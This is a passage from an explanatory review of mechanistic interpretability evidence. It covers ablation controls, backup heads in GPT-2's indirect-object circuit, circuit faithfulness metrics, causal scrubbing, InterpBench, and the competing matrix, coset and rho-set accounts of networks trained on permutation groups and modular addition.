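Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts, then measured each head's effect separately on another 100 and averaged the results. For one control, Huang drew five heads at random from the whole model 1,000 times. For the other, Huang made 1,000 draws that replaced the selected heads with others from the same layers. Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a six-layer model from the same family. The effects below are drops in log-probability.

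| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two ways of zeroing heads | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Heads shared by the two top-five lists | 0 | 0 |
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect on copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect on copying, other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
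| Effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, the selected heads had a larger effect on copying than any of the 1,000 draws in either control (p = 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws). A drop of 0.412 lowers the probability of the right word by about a third. The ranking of heads was also stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the GPT-2 data.

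It is much less clear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. In GPT-2 small, zeroing them lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273, two-thirds of the effect on copying. The difference between the tasks was only weakly distinguishable from the difference when random heads were zeroed (p = 0.078). In a single rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the effect was specific to copying (p = 0.001).

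Arithmetic is not an ideal control here, because GPT-2 can't do it. The model never gives the correct answer, so the selected heads are hardly doing addition when they contribute to that answer's log-probability. They may just make a number more likely after an equals sign. A control task that the model can do would be more informative.

Huang does not claim that the five heads compute the copying. Induction heads would be the obvious mechanism, but they need the output of a head in an earlier layer, and three of the five selected heads are in the first layer. Those three can't be induction heads, though they might supply something that induction heads use. Huang also tried only zero ablation, not mean ablation, so part of the effect could come from the unusual activations that zeroing produces.

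### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

An ablation that has no effect can also mislead. If the model already fails the task, as GPT-2 does with arithmetic, its accuracy has little room to fall even if the ablated component matters. Backup components can also hide an effect. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in their GPT-2 small circuit, other heads partly took over the same function.

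In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text breaks off just before it names the person John hands a drink to. GPT-2 small gives the correct name (here "Mary") a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. They attribute this to 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* detect the repeated name, with help from *induction heads* and *previous token heads*. *S-inhibition heads* use this signal to steer the attention of *name movers* away from the repeated name and towards the other name, which the name movers copy to the output. *Negative name movers* lower the correct name's logit, perhaps as a hedge against confident errors.

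When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled the eight with the largest direct influence *backup name movers*, which became the seventh class of heads. Someone who had started with this ablation could easily have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

*The Hydra Effect* examined this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the leading word, with every other layer held fixed. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let everything after it recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would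 expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later layers.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted that word was gone. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that adds 10 points to the right answer would reduce its score by only about 3.

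The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation still provides some signal. The study examined whole layers, so it doesn't show which heads took over or whether the same ones do so each time. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

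One way to deal with backups is to stop them from responding to the ablation. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) remove a set of components while pinning some of the later ones to their values from the intact run. They average the effect over many random choices of what to remove and what to pin. In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary ablation gives the backups a higher score (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). With pinning, the backups score 0.60 and the name movers 1.16.

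The 0.74 suggests that patching the backups harms a model whose name movers still work, which fits poorly with the idea that the backups contribute only after a knockout. Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so the label "backup" may oversimplify what some of them do.

Ordinary ablation and the pinned version are both valid, but they serve different purposes. An engineer who plans to delete the name movers needs ordinary ablation, because it shows what the model will do afterwards with the backups active. Describing how the model normally produces "Mary" requires the pinned version. A paper that reports only one number should state which purpose it serves.

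### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Backup pathways also make a whole circuit harder to evaluate. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating one. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model, *C* the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated, and *K* any set of heads in the circuit.

- *Faithfulness*: the gap between *F*(*M*) and *F*(*C*) is small.
- *Completeness*: the gap between *F*(*M* without *K*) and *F*(*C* without *K*) stays small, whichever *K* one removes.
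- *Minimality*: for every head in the circuit, there is some *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing that head as well makes a clear difference.

The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 0.46 lower, a 13% gap, so papers usually describe the circuit as 87% faithful. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backups and negative name movers. It scored within 0.1 of the full model, making it about 97% faithful, so it is the better circuit on faithfulness alone even though it is missing whole classes of heads.

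The completeness test distinguishes the two circuits. Removing the name movers from the full model does little harm because the backups take over, but removing them from the simpler circuit leaves nothing to produce the name. The 26-head circuit did well on this test when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the team searched for the worst possible *K*, however, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit's worst gaps were about as large. The sets that exposed the 26-head circuit's gaps mostly mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so they showed that the circuit is incomplete without revealing what it is missing.

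All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. A head passed if removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, with *K* chosen to bring out that head's effect.

The paper's most informative test may be one without ablation. If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause where John hands over the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. This prediction could have failed, and its success is good evidence that GPT-2 avoids repeated names. It is weaker evidence for the 26 heads, since any mechanism that avoids repeated names would produce the same errors. Wang and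 colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two scores for what happens when researchers remove a circuit instead of isolating it:

kill = (intact score − score without the circuit) / (intact score − score without any candidate component)

net = kill, capped at 1 − average damage to other tasks

Damage to each other task is the circuit's kill score on that task, or zero if performance improves. The net score thus serves as a control for circuits, just as the arithmetic task was meant to be one for Huang's heads. A circuit made of general-purpose components can have a high kill score, but its net score will be low.

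### How the same circuit scores above 100%

The 87% score depends on the method as well as the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into a circuit score, including the replacement value, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and whether to ablate at every word position. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made all the same choices.

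Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every position, instead of only those that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the scores, with a median well above 100% when the test took word positions into account. They find that result worrying because that version of the test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Averaging over more sentences also raised the scores.

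The score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on both. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 3/3, or 100%. Dividing first gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%. On the real circuit, dividing first also gave much higher scores. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

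The example also shows that a circuit can match the model perfectly on average but poorly on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between prompts and concluded that the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the circuit is how GPT-2 does the task, unless something outside the circuit makes up the difference on each sentence.

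Some of the variation is legitimate, because different ablations test the circuit on different tasks. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to compute this itself. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Neither is the correct test in general, but a paper that claims to explain "the task" should specify which task.

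### Testing the circuit against random ones

A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- *Independence*: with the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's scores have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
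- *Minimality*: removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added themselves.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, and both passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years, failed every test.

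The circuit in the two-prompt example above scores higher on one prompt and lower on the other, so it would pass the equivalence test on a dataset of such pairs, yet a circuit that fell short by a tiny amount on every prompt would fail. Passing one of the strict tests means only that the data did not contradict the hypothesis, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure, so failures are more informative than passes.

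Two looser tests compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of the null testing it recommends. But because the random circuits come from the same trained network, the tests can only show whether this circuit is special within GPT-2, not whether the same search would have found an equally good circuit in a network with random weights.

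Shi and colleagues also found that knocking out the indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they zeroed them. More damage therefore doesn't always mean that more of the mechanism is gone. They could also remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's connections, and about half of the year-comparison circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

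The indirect-object circuit therefore does far better than chance but is clearly not the whole mechanism. Beating random circuits also doesn't show that it is unique, since other searches have found many small circuits in GPT-2 that can do the task in isolation.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests check which heads belong to the circuit, but Wang and colleagues also claimed that information travels between those heads along particular routes. *Causal scrubbing* introduced a stricter way to test such claims. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about which paths through the network matter, and an algorithm ablates the activations everywhere else. In practice, according to *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, this roughly amounts to replacing the supposedly unimportant activations with those from another input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform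 well.

Variengien, who co-wrote the circuit paper, later applied the method to the indirect-object circuit and reported the results in an online comment. The first test left the MLP layers alone, because the paper didn't cover them, and allowed information to reach each head only along the routes in the circuit diagram. The model kept 50% of its logit difference. A second test specified in more detail how heads in the circuit receive information from the MLP layers and from each other, and the model kept 22%.

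The results varied greatly between sentences, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test. With about 100 sentences, the uncertainty in the average is roughly 6 points, so noise alone can't explain the gap between 50% and 87%. Variengien suggests two causes. The first is that substituting values from another sentence does more damage than substituting averages, as Miller and colleagues also found. The second is that the original test removed heads but still let the induction heads' output reach the name movers directly. Scrubbing blocks that route, since the hypothesis says this information passes through the S-inhibition heads.

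Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than its faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to seriously question the paper's claims. He thinks the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for this behaviour, though many other paths also matter and have no short description. That seems a fair reading of the 50%, but the 22% is more worrying if the diagram is meant to show how the heads interact.

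Scrubbing also usually reports an average, so a wrong hypothesis can pass if scrubbing improves the network's performance on some inputs and worsens it on others.

### Networks with a known mechanism

None of these tests can show how often a circuit method finds the right parts, because nobody knows which parts of GPT-2 are the right ones. Researchers can get around this by building networks with known circuits. Tracr builds such networks directly, but most of their weights are zero, so they are poor stand-ins for trained networks.

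Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Training starts from a map between the steps of the algorithm and parts of the network. It then penalises the network in three cases:

1. The network gives a wrong answer in normal running.
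2. Swapping a circuit part's activation between two inputs doesn't change the output in the way the algorithm predicts.
3. Swapping the activation of any part outside the circuit changes the output.

The third penalty is new. Without it, parts outside the intended circuit sometimes strongly influenced the output, even though the circuit parts behaved as planned. Training of the 16 main models continued until they passed every swap test on held-out data.

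Gupta and colleagues then compared five discovery methods on those 16 models. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by ablation, clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the two was much less clear. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each ablation's effect from gradients instead of running it, did poorly. A refinement that averages gradients along a path between two inputs performed similarly to ACDC. These results give a reason to distrust GPT-2 circuits supported only by the simplest gradient estimate.

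Even in a compiled network, the correct circuit depends on the ablation used to test it. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the network, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first test. Earlier work had defined the true circuit by zeroing, then used it to grade methods that swap values between inputs, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded three methods against the circuit defined by swapping, all three recovered it perfectly, both on this network and on one that reverses a sequence.

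The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, includes an InterpBench model whose correct circuit is known. For ordinary language models, where the correct circuit is not known, it instead measures faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition built on MIB, found that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that one of MIB's two summary scores increases when a circuit overshoots the full model, so a higher score can mean a worse match.

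Another common check is whether a new method recovers the published circuit. One entry described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) traces whole paths from input to output and recovers the known indirect-object circuit. This shows that the two methods agree, but it would be a mistake to treat the published circuit as ground truth, given the completeness and scrubbing results.

It is uncertain how far success on InterpBench carries over to natural models. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and tracked accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the InterpBench models responded more like ordinarily trained networks than the Tracr models did. But these networks are tiny. Most have four or fewer heads per layer, and each network does a single task. GPT-2's heads serve many tasks, which is why general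 damage from ablation is such a problem there.

InterpBench models also largely lack backup pathways because of how they are trained. If a second pathway took over whenever a circuit part changed, the output would no longer follow the algorithm, and the second penalty would train that pathway away. A discovery method can therefore get a perfect score on InterpBench even if it can't handle the kind of self-repair that hid GPT-2's name movers, though failure on these models is still a strong reason to doubt a method. A more demanding benchmark would include networks deliberately built with backups.

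## Algebra networks: the same plots, competing algorithms

InterpBench forces each network to follow an algorithm chosen in advance, which provides the ground truth. Networks trained on an algebra task offer another kind of test case, because training doesn't prescribe the algorithm they learn, but the task is simple enough for researchers to understand completely and test on every possible input. Three teams studied such networks with the same design and task, and largely agreed on what the measurements looked like. But the first two described different algorithms, and the third argued that neither description was complete.

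### Permutations and their matrices

A permutation of five items is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 in total. Making one rearrangement after another is also a permutation, called their product. The order matters, because swapping the items in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the swaps in reverse order. The 120 permutations form S5, which is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that one can combine and undo.

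The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and must output the product *ab*, which applies *b* first and then *a*. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number that depends on *a* to a number that depends on *b*, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. A final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into 120 logits, one for each possible answer. A computer can check all 14,400 input pairs in seconds.

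A *representation* of the group assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. The simplest useful one is the sign, which assigns 1 to a permutation made from an even number of swaps and −1 to one made from an odd number. Another assigns each permutation a 5×5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates. These matrices never change the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional "standard" representation. A representation is *irreducible* if it can't be split into smaller ones, and S5 has seven irreducible representations.

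### The claim that the network multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network does the following, where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*:

1. The embeddings look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the final layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*.

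If *c* is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. The correct answer therefore gets the highest logit.

They offered four lines of evidence from a network trained on S5:

- **Logits.** The logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the traces for the sign representation, 0.767 with those for the standard one, and zero with the rest. The two together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.
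- **Embeddings.** The same two representations accounted for almost all the variance in the input embeddings and 94% of it in the output matrix. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, which is 16 for a 4×4 matrix plus one for the sign.
- **Neurons.** Of the 128 neurons, 7 dealt only with the sign and 119 only with the standard representation, while 2 never fired. A linear change of coordinates recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' outputs, with an error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard representation.
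- **Ablations.** Removing the part of the neurons' outputs that corresponded to the standard ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing (about 4.8). Replacing the neurons' outputs with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues then trained two types of network on seven groups, with four training runs each, and found the same pattern. The figures had therefore replicated widely before anyone proposed a different mechanism.

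The weak point is step 2. Recovering ρ(*ab*) from the neurons is much like training a probe, so it doesn't show how the neurons computed the product. Any network with a linear last layer needs the product in some linearly readable form to answer. The multiplication was worked out explicitly for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, but not for the 4×4 matrices the network relies on most.

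### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and another 100 on permutations of six items. They too found that the weights concentrate on particular representations, that the logits correlate with the traces, and that the weights showing this concentration are essential to performance. But they found no evidence that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign representation.

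They propose that the network uses *cosets*. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone form a *subgroup*, because combining any two of them gives another. Following each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send place 5 to place 1. S5 divides into five cosets of equal size, one for each possible destination of place 5.

The team noticed these when they plotted a neuron's inputs as a histogram and saw a few sharp spikes instead of a smooth spread. Each spike corresponded to a coset. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that best fitted each neuron. For more than 99% of the neurons, some subgroup met their criterion for concentration on cosets, and most of these neurons hardly varied within a coset.

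The simplest case is a neuron that helps determine the sign of the product. Its input is the sign of the left permutation minus the sign of the right one.

| Left | Right | Product | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

If the neuron fires, the product is odd. If it doesn't, the product could be either, because the ReLU sets the negative value in the last row to zero. A second neuron with both signs reversed fires in exactly that row, so the two together determine whether the product is odd.

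Other neurons work similarly with more cosets. One of the paper's examples in effect tests whether the product sends place 5 to place 1. The right permutation acts first and sends place 5 to some intermediate place. The product sends 5 to 1 exactly when the left permutation sends that same place to 1. The neuron gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on the left side and the opposite values on the right, so the two values sum to 0 if the places match and to something else if they don't. A firing neuron therefore rules out every answer that sends 5 to 1. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the product.

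### Why counting cosets gives the same logits

This account also explains the correlation that had supported matrix multiplication. Suppose the network scores each candidate *c* by counting these place-to-place cosets that it shares with the true product *ab*. This count is the number of places that *c* and *ab* send to the same destination.

The 5×5 matrix of a permutation has a 1 on its diagonal for every place that the permutation leaves alone, so its trace counts those places. For the combined permutation *abc*⁻¹, this is again the number of places where *c* and *ab* agree. The standard representation leaves out one direction, which lowers the trace by 1. Therefore

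shared cosets = 1 + trace of the standard representation at *abc*⁻¹

Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the answer. In this case, a network that counts cosets and one that multiplies 4×4 matrices have effectively the same logits, so no plot of the logits could tell them apart. Stander and colleagues also prove more generally that counting cosets of other subgroups still gives logits that correlate with the traces.

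The ablations don't distinguish between the accounts either, because the neurons that concentrate on a representation are largely the ones that concentrate on cosets. Removing them should damage the network whichever account is right. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5, removing the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets made no difference to accuracy, which is also what we would expect under the matrix account if those neurons carry no representation.

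Some of the evidence favours cosets. Matrix multiplication doesn't explain why a neuron would take only a few distinct values. Neurons that respond to the same coset also have similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation is about zero for neurons that respond to cosets of closely related subgroups.

### Interventions on the coset circuit

Stander and colleagues knew that several theories could fit the same observations, so they also tested theirs by altering the network. If the left and right sides must cancel, reversing the sign of one side should ruin the network's accuracy, but reversing both should not. Accuracy was 0% after they reversed either side alone and 100% after they reversed both.

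Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. In the sign example, this lets one neuron replace two, because it now fires in both rows where the product is odd. Although the networks had never trained with this function, their average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues call this a very strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict.

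The predictions were specific, could have failed, and held in 128 networks, which seems to be the kind of evidence the earlier work lacked. But nobody had checked whether a network without cosets would pass the same tests.

### The same interventions without cosets

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that disputed the patching illusion, ran that check in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They trained 128 networks to add numbers modulo 53, where the sum starts again from 0 on reaching 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so a network can't solve the task with Stander's cosets.

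| Intervention | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one side | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sides | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

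Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both groups. With the absolute value, the loss on addition fell as well, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

The effect of the absolute value follows from the identity ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, the *x*/2 parts cancel when the final layer adds up the neurons, which leaves only the |*x*|/2 parts. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal and makes a network that is already right more confident. Reversing both sides does no harm because |−*x*| = |*x*|.

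Swapping the embeddings is even less informative, because it also ruined the network trained on addition, where order doesn't affect the answer. That network failed because the swap sent each embedding through weights trained on the other. So the drop on permutations is not evidence that the network tracks left and right cosets.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions neither count against the coset account nor strongly support it. They suggest that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation when they fail, but only weaker evidence for it when they succeed. The interventions on permutations confirmed that the network depends mainly on the size of the neurons' sums, not their sign, but several algorithms share this property.

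### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues think both earlier teams described individual neurons correctly but didn't explain how the neurons combine to give the answer. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum should be when they don't. If the sum were often close to zero for wrong answers too, the network would make many mistakes. The coset account also leaves most of the output weights undetermined and omits the bias, a constant added to each logit.

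Wu and colleagues' own account is easier to picture with four items than with five. Each permutation of four items corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a regular tetrahedron that rearranges its corners. For five items, the equivalent figure has five corners in four dimensions, and the matrices of the standard representation rearrange those corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a *ρ-set*.

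In the ideal circuit, each neuron has two of these corners, **p** and **q**, and all the neurons share one direction **v**. Up to scaling, the neuron computes

output = ReLU(**p** · ρ(*a*)**v** − **v** · ρ(*b*)**q**)

and contributes to the logit of each candidate *c* with the weight −**p** · ρ(*c*)**q**. If the true product moves corner **q** to corner **p**, the two terms inside the ReLU are equal and the neuron is silent. If the neuron fires, the product does not move **q** to **p**, and the output weight lowers the logits of all the candidates that do.

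The candidates that move **q** to **p** form one of Stander's cosets, and the matrices ρ are those of Chughtai and colleagues. For a single embedding function of a single neuron, the new description is logically equivalent to these two earlier accounts combined. It adds that the neurons, as a set, cover all 25 pairs of corners with equal weight and all use the same **v**. Together, these conditions ensure that the correct answer leads by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

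This also accounts for a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S5 has two four-dimensional representations, but networks learned the standard one far more often than the other. The smallest figure for the standard representation has 5 corners (at least 25 neurons for a complete circuit), while the smallest for the other has 10 (at least 100 neurons). How often networks learn each representation of S5 follows the size of its smallest figure more closely than its dimension. Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies when they noticed this, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

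### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used *compact proofs*, a method introduced by Gross and others. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. A program takes the explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy, which must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false.

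The program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest lead that the correct answer can have over any wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how much of that lead could disappear because the real network's weights differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must be right on all of those.

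Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, its answer must be correct, but if it could reduce the lead by 12, the program can't guarantee a correct answer for that input. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the bound becomes very weak.

The explanation must also require less computation than running the network on all 14,400 inputs. The ρ-set account achieves this in step 2, where the program can check the lead with a single run of the idealised network if the lead is the same on every input. The whole calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

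Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5, whose true accuracy averaged 100%.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account, the 55% of networks it fits | 91.7% |

The bound was usually either close to 100% or exactly 0%, so the 50.4% average does not describe a typical network. Almost all of it comes from the 55% of networks that averaged 91.7%, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%. The team inspected the other networks and found that some used different directions **v** for different neurons and others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners. The networks with varying directions also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution.

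The neurons in all 100 networks concentrated on single representations and on cosets, as the two earlier papers reported, so a second team could have reproduced both sets of plots on all of them. But the best available account of the mechanism fits only about half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand the rest. They discovered this gap only because the proofs failed.

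A poor bound, such as the 0% for cosets, shows that an explanation is incomplete or hard to formalise, not that it is false. The coset account left many details open, and the program had to use the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival account, also had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. To be fair to the coset account, they trained extra networks without the bias that it ignores, but the bound stayed at 0%.

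A high bound is much stronger evidence, because the guarantee holds whatever the researchers believed. Proofs and interventions therefore have opposite strengths, and Wu and colleagues recommend using both. But proofs are hard to scale. Checking every input by brute force takes about two seconds here, whereas nobody can list all the inputs to a language model or write down the correct output for each.

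### Clocks and pizzas

Addition has its own version of the dispute. Networks trained to add numbers modulo *p* usually place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the embeddings, the number *a* appears as the point

(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

where *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. A network generally uses several circles with different values of *k*. Nanda and others had found this Fourier structure, so called because it consists of waves of different frequencies, and concluded that the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30°, the position of 1.

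Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm that uses the same circles. Adding angles requires the network to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. They also trained a network with constant attention weights, which can't multiply this way and instead takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on *a* + *b*, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the "pizza" that contains the midpoint.

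A standard identity for adding cosines gives the position of the midpoint as

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The second factor gives the line and the first gives the distance from the centre. The logits for a candidate *c* are then

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, this factor is |cos 105°|, or about 0.26, so the pizza formula gives the right answer about a quarter of the value that the clock formula does. For 1 + 7, the points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the factor is 0. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

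The embeddings form circles under both algorithms, so plotting them can't show which one the network uses. Zhong and colleagues looked at the logits instead. In the constant-attention network, after they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have considered 75% decent support for it, but any formula that peaks at the correct answer will explain a good share of the variance in the logits of a network that gets the answer right. This also makes the 84.8% reported for matrix multiplication less impressive, although the tasks differ.

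Two further measurements distinguished the networks. The first is the ratio of the correct logit's variation among pairs with the same *a* − *b* to its variation across all pairs. This ratio should be low for the pizza algorithm, where the correct logit depends on *a* − *b*, and it was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. The second measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect the logits in the same way, as the pizza algorithm requires. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. Zhong and colleagues also varied the network's width and attention strength, and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms, as well as networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

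### Attempts to unify the algorithms

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the differences are shallower than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can narrow the possibilities to a single number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

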